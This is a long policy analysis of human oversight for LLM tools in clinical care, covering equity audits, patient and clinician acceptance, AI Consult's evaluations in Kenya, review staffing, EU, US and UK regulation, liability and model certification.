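A tool could have the same error rate for men and women, and for patients with and without an interpreter, yet make twice as many errors for women as for men among patients with an interpreter. A real example comes from software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Young and Matthews cite a study in which such programs were wrong for fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) varied sex and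 race together to look for such combined effects in LLMs, and reported persistent biases.

### An audit of 2,000 encounters

The main difficulty in breaking results down is that small groups supply few cases. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a clinic's patients. A random audit of 2,000 encounters will include about 100 of theirs. If reviewers find errors in five of the 100, the approximate margin of error is:

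**Margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n] = 1.96 × √[0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 100] ≈ 0.043**

The observed rate is 5%, give or take about four percentage points. With so few errors, a more exact method gives a range of about 2% to 11%, so the true rate could be 10%, twice the rate for everyone else.

The clinic can reduce this uncertainty by oversampling, which means reviewing enough encounters from the small group that its share of the reviews is larger than its share of patients. The table uses assumed true error rates of 10% in the small group and 5% among other patients.

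| | Group's encounters | Margin at an observed 5% | Other encounters | Chance of detecting the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 | ±4.3 points | 1,900 | about 55% |
| Oversampling | 500 | ±1.9 points | 1,500 | about 96% |

Both audits require reviewers to read 2,000 encounters. Oversampling raises the margin of error for other patients only slightly, from 1.0 to 1.1 points. However, the clinic needs a pool of about 10,000 encounters to find 500 from the group, so a small clinic may have to wait longer or share data with other clinics.

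An audit that oversamples a group with a higher error rate overstates the total error rate unless the clinic corrects for the group's size. Here reviewers would expect 125 errors in 2,000 encounters, or 6.25%. Weighting the two groups' error rates by their true shares of patients gives 5.25%.

Combinations of groups need even more oversampling. If only ten of the 100 randomly audited encounters involve a woman with an interpreter, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten contains an error, even if the true error rate is 10%. Finding no errors in this group would therefore mean very little, so the audit should always include the number of encounters beside the rate.

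Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a clinic tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference where none exists. The clinic should choose the most important groups in advance and check any unexpected difference in a new sample before changing anyone's care.

### When withholding a tool makes things worse

It may seem fair to keep a tool out of use until it works equally well for everyone. But a tool that works less well for one group may still be better than the care that group receives now. In another invented example, clinicians miss serious illness at these rates:

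| | English speakers | Hausa speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the tool | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| Everyone has the tool | 6% | 16% | 10 points |
| Only English speakers have it | 6% | 20% | 14 points |

Giving everyone the tool widens the gap by two points, although both groups get better care. Withholding it only from Hausa speakers widens the gap further and leaves them no better off. Withholding it from everyone results in the smallest gap, but more people in both groups have an undetected illness.

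Evidence for this argument comes mostly from AI that is not generative. Okwei describes a smartphone system in Dominica that screened 587 people for diabetic eye disease. It found 77.5% of those who needed referral, which is poor compared with an ideal specialist but may be much better than no screening. Okwei found the strongest benefits where programmes included structured human support. Okwei also found almost no studies of whether LLMs improve outcomes for patients who speak other languages.

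The argument also depends on the tool being better than current care, and a clinic has to measure whether it is. A model that gives harmful advice in a quarter of Hausa cases could easily make care worse. The clinic should therefore compare each group's results with the same group's results from before the launch, as well as with other groups' results.

### When one group fares worse

The results should go to the person who can restrict or withdraw the tool, and to the clinicians who use it with the affected patients. The provider needs them too, just as it needs incident reports. Representatives of the affected patients should see the results early enough to influence the response. They may also know of causes the data do not show, such as an interpreter available only in the mornings. When auditors publish results by user group, as WHO recommends, they may have to combine several months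 of data for very small groups so that nobody can identify a patient.

If a group is getting worse care with the tool than before, the clinic should stop using it for that group at once and offer other help, such as a longer appointment. If the group is still better off with the tool, the clinic can keep using it while someone corrects the problem by an agreed date.

The remedy depends on the cause. If access is the problem, a clinic can provide the tool by telephone or through its staff. If the output is inaccurate in one language, the clinic may need a different model or a professional interpreter. If too few people can check the outputs, remote specialists could review the riskiest ones, or the clinic could limit the tool to tasks that its own staff can check.

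If a model gives different advice to patients with identical cases, the provider can try hiding their identity. In *EQUITRIAGE*, removing name, age and sex reduced the share of ratings that Gemini 3 Flash changed from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when the prompts were identical. Its agreement with the hospital's ratings fell by only 2.3% in relative terms. Removing the same details also balanced DeepSeek's ratings between the sexes, but when Young and Matthews restored age, the model again gave women the less urgent rating 1.25 times as often as men. A triage tool can hardly do without age, since chest pain is more worrying at 75 than at 25.

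Other details in a note can also bring bias back. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 indirect cues in emergency cases and found that they led to discriminatory advice. Another plausible remedy, asking the model to reason step by step, failed in *EQUITRIAGE*. Ratings changed more often in four of the five models and agreed less with the hospital's ratings in all five. After such a correction, the clinic should not only repeat the identity test but also audit new encounters from the affected group, since a prompt that treats paired test cases equally may still produce more errors for real patients.

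## Monitoring acceptability and feasibility

Acceptability (whether people are willing to accept a tool) and feasibility (whether a service can run it) apply to oversight of the tool as well as to the tool itself. An equity audit, for example, is possible only if patients accept that reviewers will read their records and the clinic can find enough reviewers.

### What patients accept

Thompson's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) describes a West Health-Gallup Center poll of 5,330 US adults, published in November 2026. Fifty-six percent would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions as long as their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review.

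Comfort depended much more on whether a doctor was involved than on whether the doctor or the AI took the lead. For X-rays and other images, 53% were comfortable with AI reviewing them if a doctor could override it, and 52% with a doctor deciding with some help from AI. For medication, the figures were 49% and 45%. With no doctor involved, the share who were comfortable fell to 13% for images and 11% for medication.

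These respondents probably assumed that a doctor who can overrule a wrong decision usually will. But in Biro's experiment, physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts. Before asking patients whether they accept the arrangement, a clinic could therefore tell them what share of errors its own staff catch.

Question wording also matters. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. When Pew asked how they would feel if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, 60% said uncomfortable and 30% comfortable. This question gave AI a smaller role than Gallup's but did not mention that the doctor could overrule the AI. When Pew offered human review as an option, half of the same respondents were open to AI making a diagnosis.

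| Task | Open to AI alone | Open if a human does a final review | Not open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 13% | 56% | 23% |
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% |

Discomfort was more common among people with lower incomes (65%) than among those with upper incomes (49%), according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026). Adults under 30 were the most uncomfortable age group, at 68%. A clinic should therefore count refusals by income and age group.

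Acceptance can also fall. SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI* reports that the share of US adults open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, instead describes patients as becoming more comfortable with AI decisions. The two polls asked different questions, so both trends may be real. A clinic has to repeat the same question to track its own trend.

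Patients cannot accept or refuse a tool they do not know about. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 46% of adults were unsure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say over its use. TechTarget reports a poll in which 83% thought they should have the right to opt out. If the only notice is a poster in the waiting room, an opt-out rate of 1% is weak evidence that patients accept the tool. The clinic should ask a sample of patients after their visits whether anyone told them about the tool and whether they felt free to refuse it.

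Patients who accept an AI tool may still object to people reading their records to check it. In the safety study of AI Consult, 30 doctors read patients' records with names and other identifying details removed. An ethics committee waived the requirement for individual consent, and the researchers excluded patients who had opted out of research. A clinic can offer the same choice for routine audits, but its audits will then miss errors in the care of patients who opt out.

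### What clinicians accept

Clinicians seem to underestimate their patients' willingness. In Gallup's separate survey of 1,007 US clinicians, 36% thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override. Thompson subtracts this from the 56% of patients who were comfortable and reports a 20-point gap. The subtraction has no clear meaning, because the 56% is a share of patients and the 36% is a share of clinicians. Still, nearly two thirds of clinicians did not expect most of their patients to be comfortable, although Gallup found that most patients were.

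In the same survey, 89% of clinicians had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20% had any formal training in it. Among primary care doctors, 53% had used it to review test results or images. Staff can therefore accept a tool well before they know how to check it.

Approval was even stronger in Kenya. During the 2025 study of the automatic AI Consult, every surveyed clinician with access said it improved quality, and 75% called the improvement substantial, as Korom and colleagues report in a 2026 abstract. However, the clinicians worked for the company that built the tool, and neither this study nor the later trial found a clear effect on patients' health.

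### Who used AI Consult and who did not

In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) studied the first version of AI Consult, which staff had to open with a button. They describe the model as GPT-4, while Agweyu and colleagues identify it as GPT-4o from July 2024. Between 1 February and 1 October 2024, staff at Penda's 16 clinics used the tool in 56,050 of 258,106 visits (21.7%), and the share rose from 4% to 47%. The researchers also spoke to 42 staff, including 26 clinical officers, at eight clinics.

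The logs identified visits but not clinicians, so they cannot show who stopped using the tool. A rate of 47% could mean that every clinician opened it in about half of their visits, or that half of them opened it in every visit and the rest had stopped using it. Use also varied between clinics, from 40.7% of consultations at Umoja 2 to 80.6% at Kangemi in September 2024.

In interviews, staff explained why officers left the tool closed. Officers often skipped it when a case looked familiar and they felt confident. Some trusted it less because it recommended drugs that are unavailable in Kenya or treatment that differed from the national protocol, for example on fluids for dehydration. It also mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. When the internet connection failed, its feedback arrived late. Nine staff thought it might lengthen consultations, but 13 said it saved time they would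 have spent asking colleagues for a second opinion. Seven recalled being sceptical at first or fearing that it would replace them, but these concerns faded with training and support from colleagues.

Korom and colleagues report that officers used this version in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then made the tool run automatically. The new version checks visits whether or not the officer wants it to, so its use rate no longer measures acceptance. To measure acceptance, the clinic has to look at what officers do with the advice.

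The usage data also show that officers, who could ask for a short or a comprehensive answer, increasingly chose the short one. From July to September 2024, comprehensive answers made up about 11% of uses, not counting visits in which staff combined several kinds of answer. Agweyu's safety review examined only comprehensive answers, so its finding that 7.8% contained harmful recommendations may not apply to most of the advice officers read.

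### Why acceptance is not evidence of safety

Staff rated 31% of AI Consult's answers and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up. If the 7.8% rate of harmful answers applied to the rated ones, 1,000 of them would include about 78 harmful answers but only five with a thumbs-down. Even if all five were harmful, staff would have flagged about one harmful answer in 16. Officers may like a wrong answer because it agrees with them, and some of the harmful answers in the safety review did agree with the officer.

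Patient satisfaction is no better as a measure of safety. The clinics' satisfaction score rose from about 74 to 77 during the study, and one clinician credited AI Consult. But there was no comparison group, and in the later trial patients were equally satisfied with and without the tool.

A low override rate can be a sign of overreliance, and even a moderate rate gives little information by itself. In this invented example, two clinics each receive 1,000 outputs, of which 80 are wrong.

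| | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 70 of 80 | 30 of 920 | 10% | 10 |
| Clinic B | 8 of 80 | 92 of 920 | 10% | 72 |

Clinic B's staff reject correct and incorrect advice equally often, so they are not telling the two apart. Only an expert review of accepted and rejected outputs would show the difference between the clinics.

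If the override rate is lower than the error rate, staff must be accepting some wrong outputs. Suppose Clinic A's override rate fell to 4% while 8% of outputs were still wrong. Its staff would then accept at least 40 wrong outputs in every 1,000, even if they overrode only wrong outputs.

An officer's rejection of the tool's advice is not evidence that the advice was dangerous. In 362 of the 1,469 encounters in the safety review, officers kept to a potentially harmful plan even though the tool had given them helpful advice.

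Officers should be able to record with one click why they overrode the tool. If they often choose "drug not available", the provider can correct the tool's instructions. If they often choose "no time to read", the clinic has a staffing problem.

| Measure of acceptability | How to count it | What to read beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Patients who knew about the tool and agreed to it, per 100 asked after a visit | Whether they felt free to refuse |
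| Opt-outs | Refusals per 100 patients whom staff told, by group | Waiting times and errors for those who refused |
| Use over time | Visits with the tool per 100 eligible visits, for each clinician | Errors in visits with and without it |
| Overrides, with reasons | Rejected outputs per 100 | Experts' ratings of accepted and rejected outputs |

### What oversight requires locally

A health service may be able to run an AI tool but not oversee it. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Baka, Krischer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 people who research or develop AI for health in 13 of these countries. Several described a shortage of local people trained to oversee AI. One said that teams mostly reacted to problems and had no structured system for monitoring AI before deployment. Some depended on foreign experts, whose guidelines did not always fit local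 conditions. Another participant's team reviewed its AI's answers every day, so close oversight is possible in these countries.

Participants also described clinics and communities without reliable internet or electricity, and models that work poorly in local languages. One estimated that 60% to 70% of people in their country had no regular internet access. The study covers healthcare AI in general, and its authors recruited mainly people with grants from a Canadian development agency. Teams without such funding may face greater difficulties, and clinicians and patients might name different problems.

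Obong'o and colleagues recommend that a clinic check its electricity, computers and internet connection before introducing such a tool, and have a plan for when they fail. The clinic also needs detailed digital records, since the model can respond only to what the record contains. Penda is better equipped than most clinics in Kenya, yet its staff still complained about the internet connection.

### Staffing a review team

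Suppose a group of clinics produces 12,000 outputs a month, roughly the number of consultations in which Penda's staff used AI Consult in mid-2024. Doctors review a random 2% of the outputs and 60 more that drew complaints or incident reports. As in Agweyu's study, a second doctor independently reads 10% of the cases. The reading times and the figure of 24 harmful outputs (8% of those reviewed) are assumptions.

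| Task | Number per month | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 240 | 15 | 60 |
| Complaints and incidents | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Second readings | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Following up harmful outputs | 24 | 30 | 12 |
| Total | | | 94.5 |

The number of reviewers follows from the hours each can give:

**Reviewers needed = monthly hours of work ÷ monthly hours per reviewer**

A reviewer who works 20 hours a month and spends one hour re-rating old cases to keep standards consistent has 19 left for new cases. The clinics have 94.5 hours of reviewing a month, so they need just under five reviewers (94.5 ÷ 19) and should hire a sixth to cover leave and illness. Including the re-rating, the team spends about eight hours per 1,000 outputs. At $15 an hour, review costs about 12 cents per output, slightly more than AI Consult's net saving per patient.

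Having these doctors read every output would take 3,000 hours a month, or 158 part-time reviewers. Penda had only about 100 officers in the trial.

The sample does not have to grow with the number of outputs. The automatic version of AI Consult made more than 8,000 model calls a day, and reading 2% of them would take about 1,200 hours a month. But with a random sample of 240 outputs, the clinics can estimate an error rate of 7.8% to within about 3.4 percentage points, whether they produce 12,000 outputs or 240,000. They should therefore review a fixed number of outputs, and review more when they need separate results for one clinic or a small group of patients.

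Finding reviewers was feasible in Nairobi. Penda's advertisement drew 162 applicants, of whom 46 met the requirements and 30 received offers. The reviewers trained for half a day and then rated 30 test records to show that they applied the same standard. They worked through an online portal, so a clinic in a rural district with no doctors to spare could hire reviewers who live elsewhere.

### Backlogs, downtime and repairs

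If two of the five reviewers leave, the other three can do only 57 of the 94.5 hours of work each month. After three months they are 112.5 hours behind, which is about two months of work for them. If they read outputs in order, they will not see a new error for about two months. The clinics should therefore track the age of the oldest unread output as well as the number waiting.

Agweyu's safety review shows how late findings can arrive. The encounters took place from July to September 2024, but Penda did not advertise for reviewers until 30 January 2025, the day the study of the automatic version began. Routine monitoring should be faster than this research project, but reviewers can still end up assessing a version that the service has already replaced.

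Measuring downtime in hours can also mislead, so it is better to count the visits in which advice was missing or came too late. A tool that is unavailable 1% of the time is down for about seven hours a month. In clinics that are open day and night and have 12,000 visits a month, this would affect about 120 visits on average, but far more if the tool always failed on busy mornings. The clinics should also record when the log fails while the tool keeps running, because reviewers cannot find errors made in those hours.

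The time to correct a fault runs from the first wrong output until a corrected version passes its tests. Suppose a tool starts to mistake a cough syrup for an antibiotic on 1 March. An officer reports it on 12 March, a manager reads the report on 26 March, the provider changes the instructions the next day, and the new version passes on 29 March. The correction took 28 days, and the report went unread for 14 of them. By recording each date, the clinics can see that they need someone to read reports sooner rather than a faster provider.

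### Readiness to govern and the cost of delay

A report from WHO's Regional Office for Europe argues that responsible progress should be measured by readiness to govern AI, not speed of deployment. It presents the conclusions of a five-week online discussion in late 2025, with participants from 105 countries. According to UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*, participants saw weak institutions as a greater obstacle than the technology and wanted health systems to be willing to delay or reject tools they cannot govern responsibly. Infobae's *Un foro de la OMS pide que el avance de la IA* (2 September 2026) notes that these are the participants' views and not necessarily WHO's official position. The participants were not a representative sample.

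In July 2026, Hans Kluge, who heads WHO/Europe, reported in *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible* (Kluge, 2026) that 8% of countries in the region had a strategy for AI in health, while nearly two thirds were already using AI in diagnostics and half had introduced chatbots for patients. Only one in four offered AI training to working health professionals. Kluge argued that harm to people increases the longer governance lags behind, but he did not estimate that harm.

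A national strategy is a weak sign of readiness in a particular clinic, because a country can have one while its hospitals have no reviewers. A hospital can also monitor its tools well without a national strategy. The age of the review backlog and the time to correct a fault measure readiness more directly.

Waiting can also harm patients, especially where clinicians are few and have no senior colleague to ask. In Agweyu's safety review, the officers' own first notes carried a risk of severe or life-threatening harm in 9% of encounters, though officers may have opened the tool more often for difficult cases. Korom and colleagues project that the automatic version would prevent treatment errors in 28,880 visits a year across Penda's clinics, or about 2,400 for each month of delay. Some of the researchers Baka interviewed complained that ethics committees delayed projects without making them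 safer.

However, most of these errors would not injure anyone, so the trial's results give a better idea of how delay affects patients. For 12,000 patients a month, the best estimate is 60 fewer treatment failures with the tool. The plausible range is from 156 fewer to 12 more, so a month's delay could cause harm or prevent it.

Waiting is easiest to justify when the preparations are short and directly protect patients. A clinic group may need a few months to set up a log, hire six reviewers and give someone the authority to pause the tool. Waiting years for a national strategy could harm patients much more, and nobody has shown that it would make the clinics' tool safer. The group could start at two clinics and add others only while no output waits more than, say, two weeks for review.

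## What law and regulators require, and who is responsible

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them, and requires clinics that use those systems to appoint people to do so. The US and the UK rely mainly on their rules for medical devices, so how they regulate a tool depends on whether it counts as a device.

### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

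Article 14 of the Act covers the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
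- stop it safely

The provider can build some oversight measures into the system and leave others to the deployer, but it has to identify both kinds before the system goes on the market.

The AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name, but it only requires providers to enable people "to remain aware" of it. A provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough, although even the AI-trained physicians in the first Lahore trial followed wrong advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also examines how hard the awareness duty would be to enforce. A regulator could more easily enforce a duty to test the system with planted errors and publish how often users resisted them.

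Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. It requires such confirmation, by at least two people, only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program that would issue the final result, without human review, for prostate scans it confidently classes as free of significant cancer, and send the rest to a radiologist. The program is not generative, but the same article would apply to a high-risk LLM.

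The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, which in health care is usually a hospital or clinic, to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements overlap with the four conditions for effective oversight, but the article does not mention time. Unless a court decided that "support" includes time, a hospital could comply by appointing a trained doctor with full authority to reject outputs, even if she had only 20 seconds to review each one.

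The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

A hospital must keep the AI system's logs for at least six months, a minimum that may be too short. Penda began recruiting reviewers for its safety study at least six months after the first patient encounters they were to examine. A hospital that worked at that pace and kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the earliest ones before the reviewers could read them.

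### Later dates and the dispute over medical devices

In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include triage of emergency patients. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own EU safety laws.

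A medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. That covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The law firm briefing *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, from Taylor Wessing, notes that only a narrow category may avoid this classification, such as certain low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves. A general chatbot may also avoid it if its maker does not intend it for medical use, but its provider still has to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the postponement did not cover this duty.

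Many tools on sale before August 2028 will be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A generative tool's exemption can therefore depend on whether replacing the underlying LLM counts as a significant change. If it does, some providers may keep an outdated LLM to avoid the cost of compliance.

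Manufacturers had wanted to avoid the double set of rules entirely. On the day of the political agreement, 7 May 2026, the industry association MedTech Europe (2026) complained that industrial AI had received an exemption but medical devices had not. It wanted authorities to enforce the AI requirements through the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) alone.

The manufacturers may still get much of what they want through a separate reform of the MDR. In December 2025 the Commission proposed limiting the AI Act's application to medical devices, and several governments support this, according to the Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee also backed removing duplicate requirements. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi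 dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee still wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. None of this is law yet, and in June Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027.

The committee's reservation matters because the MDR does not duplicate the AI Act's duties on human oversight. Shojaei's group sorted the duties that apply after a device goes on sale into ten categories and found that those on human oversight came almost entirely from the AI Act, while only the MDR requires manufacturers to report trends in non-serious incidents. If the EU removed the AI Act's duties for devices without adding new ones to the MDR, hospitals would lose most of the legal basis for demanding a tool that their staff can oversee.

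### When US decision support counts as a device

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not regulate it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, the software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
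- It advises a health professional, not a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of the advice independently, so that she does not have to rely primarily on it.

Under the fourth condition, the legal definition depends partly on whether the clinician can check the advice. This suits a program that applies a published rule, because the doctor can read the rule and repeat the calculation. An LLM can also give reasons, but Ashoo notes that it generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, so the explanation may not show how it reached the answer. He cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 in which the rate of support from evidence was only 60% to 65%. Links to real sources would help, but in Chanda's study they also made wrong answers more persuasive.

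In its 2022 guidance, the FDA took automation bias into account and treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation rather than a list of options. The agency relaxed this in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The FDA had good reason to make the change, since adding poor options to a list just to avoid regulation helps nobody. But the software now determines whether only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees one answer has nothing to compare it with, so her review of the basis for that answer matters more than before. The FDA made the change through guidance, which it can withdraw without a new law.

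States have added their own rules. Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics and hospitals to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health and to explain how to reach a person. The requirement does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption gives clinics a reason to have staff review drafts, but it also means that patients receive no notice when the review is careless. The flawed drafts that physicians missed in Biro's experiment could all have been sent without a disclosure.

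Another California law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, which people use for social contact. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. The law does not cover every chatbot that people consult about their health, and the procedures may not work, as ChatGPT Health's erratic crisis banner showed.

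### The UK's approach

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose as a medical device, and makers of those in the lowest risk class can declare for themselves that they meet the rules. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to be a medical device. Separate NHS safety standards require both the maker and the health organisation to identify hazards and name a clinician responsible for safety.

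Critics disagree about whether such rules are too weak or too strict. In the Canadian opinion piece *Governing generative AI*, Falk (2026) calls self-certification "largely performative". But he also cites a late 2025 Royal College of Physicians report as evidence that keeping good tools from doctors backfires. He says UK doctors who lacked decision support designed for clinicians turned to ChatGPT and similar products, which he considers less safe and which nobody monitors.

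In September 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers on the Kenyan trial. The commission asked for evidence on how to modernise the rules, how to keep patients safe as systems change after launch, and how to divide responsibility between regulators, companies, health organisations and individuals. It is advisory, so its recommendations create no duties until the government or the MHRA acts on them.

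### One injury and three parties

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, visits a hospital clinic with a chest infection. The clinic's AI tool suggests clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect. The tool normally warns about this interaction, but since its last update it has dropped the final entries from long medication lists, so the model never received "warfarin". The doctor accepts the suggestion during a ten-minute appointment. A week later the man has a serious bleed.

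For simplicity, assume that one company developed both the model and the tool. Each party had a chance to prevent the injury.

| | What it could have done | Its duty in the EU once the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tested the update on long lists, or displayed the list the model received | Design the tool so that users can detect faults (Article 14) |
| Hospital | Noticed similar cases and switched the tool off | Monitor the tool, report the risk and suspend use (Article 26) |
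| Doctor | Compared the suggestion with the medication list in the record | None directly as an employee, but her professional duty of care applies |

The doctor made a mistake, because warfarin was in the record and checking for interactions is ordinary practice. But she would have had difficulty noticing the fault in the tool. If it affects one visit in 2,000 and she sees 5,000 patients a year, she will encounter it two or three times a year. A hospital with 100 such doctors will have about five cases a week. If its pharmacists record the interactions they intercept, the hospital could find the pattern within weeks, and the developer could find it even sooner by combining reports from several hospitals.

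To get compensation, the patient has to rely on the law of negligence or product liability, because the AI Act's duties do not provide it. A new EU directive makes clear that software is a product, so a person injured by a defective program can claim from its maker without proving carelessness. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The patient still has to prove that the tool was defective and caused the bleed, although a court can presume this if the technical evidence is too hard for him to obtain.

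In the US, the most familiar claim is for malpractice, in which a court decides whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would. The patient can also sue the hospital for its own negligence or that of its employees. A claim against the developer is less certain, partly because courts have not always treated software as a product. The developer can also argue that it sold the tool expecting a doctor to check each suggestion. Having a doctor check the suggestions can therefore protect the developer from liability even if the checks do little to protect the patient.

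The doctor's position would be very different if the same fault had removed warfarin from the list on her screen and the patient had not mentioned it. She could then have checked carefully and still prescribed the wrong drug.

### The physician as the person responsible

The Federation of State Medical Boards, the association of boards that license and discipline US doctors, would apparently hold her responsible in both cases. Its April 2024 policy, which Ashoo quotes, describes the physician as "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm. The policy acknowledges that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but says they still have to interpret its output and justify their decision. The policy is advice to the boards and does not have the force of law.

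There are good arguments for holding the doctor responsible. The doctor has met the patient and can reject the software's advice, while the developer may not know the patient exists. Patients also benefit from having one identifiable person who answers for their care. If doctors could blame the software, some might check it less.

That last argument assumes that doctors can find the errors if they have enough reason to look, but the junior clinicians in the September 2026 study did not detect more errors when the patient had more to lose. Fear of a lawsuit might motivate clinicians more than a simulated patient's safety does, but it cannot give them more time or information. Chevon Rariy, a physician who advises the FDA on digital health, told Craven that asking overstretched clinicians to audit every output is unrealistic and unsustainable. Price also thinks policymakers expect too much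 of clinicians.

Holding the doctor responsible for everything is also inefficient, because if she or her insurer pays for the bleed, the developer has less reason to correct the medication list and the hospital has less reason to look for similar cases. It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for the errors it could reasonably have prevented. The doctor would be responsible for ignoring a drug she could see in the record, the hospital for ignoring its pharmacists' reports, and the developer for releasing an update it had not tested properly. An injured patient may then have to pursue three parties who blame one another, so a court could let him recover the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

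### Training and examining a model like a doctor

Patel and Blumenthal propose moving much of the checking from individual outputs to the model itself. They argue that nobody can test every possible interaction with a generative tool before approving it, and that such testing would not show how the tool behaves afterwards. Under their proposal, a model would first take exams like those doctors take. It would then work under expert clinicians, as a new doctor does in residency, and would need regular retraining and recertification.

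The FDA could run this system, or a new national review board with public and private members could certify models and withdraw certification. Patel and Blumenthal describe their proposal as an oversight mechanism, not a regulatory scheme, and acknowledge that it would need much research, new funding and organisations with the right expertise. They do not propose copying physician certification exactly.

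The examination is the weakest part. Falk notes that leading models were scoring above 90% on US medical licensing questions by mid-2025, so these tests hardly distinguish between them any more. In the Oxford study, high exam scores also poorly predicted how well people did when using the models.

Supervised practice would provide better evidence, but supervisors would face the same difficulties as any clinician reviewing a model's output. A board could test the supervisors with planted errors and follow up patients independently, so that certification would not depend only on what they noticed.

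Withdrawing a model's certification would also have larger effects than suspending a doctor. A hospital can usually replace one doctor, but if a board decertified a widely used model, thousands of clinics could lose it on the same day. The board would need to know beforehand whether the clinics could work without it.

Falk supports a similar system but would set the level of scrutiny by whether a tool supports a clinician's judgement or replaces it. AI scribes and most decision support could continue without formal approval if a clinician supervises them and the potential for harm stays low. Tools that act more independently would need stronger evidence. This would spare simple tools a long approval process, but a tool's category can change with how people use it. If clinicians routinely accept its advice without checking, a tool meant to support their judgement has in practice replaced it.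 Regulators would therefore have to measure how clinicians use a tool as well as review the company's stated purpose for it.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further and allowed an AI system to renew existing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, without a doctor's approval. The state announced its agreement with Doctronic, the company behind the system, in January 2026. Utah runs a programme that lets it relax particular rules for companies that test AI under agreed conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes some riskier ones, such as opioid painkillers.

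The patient answers the system's questions, and the system refers uncertain cases to a doctor. At first, doctors also review the system's decisions. Once they have reviewed 250 renewals in a class of drugs, the system can renew drugs in that class by itself, and doctors see only the cases it refers.

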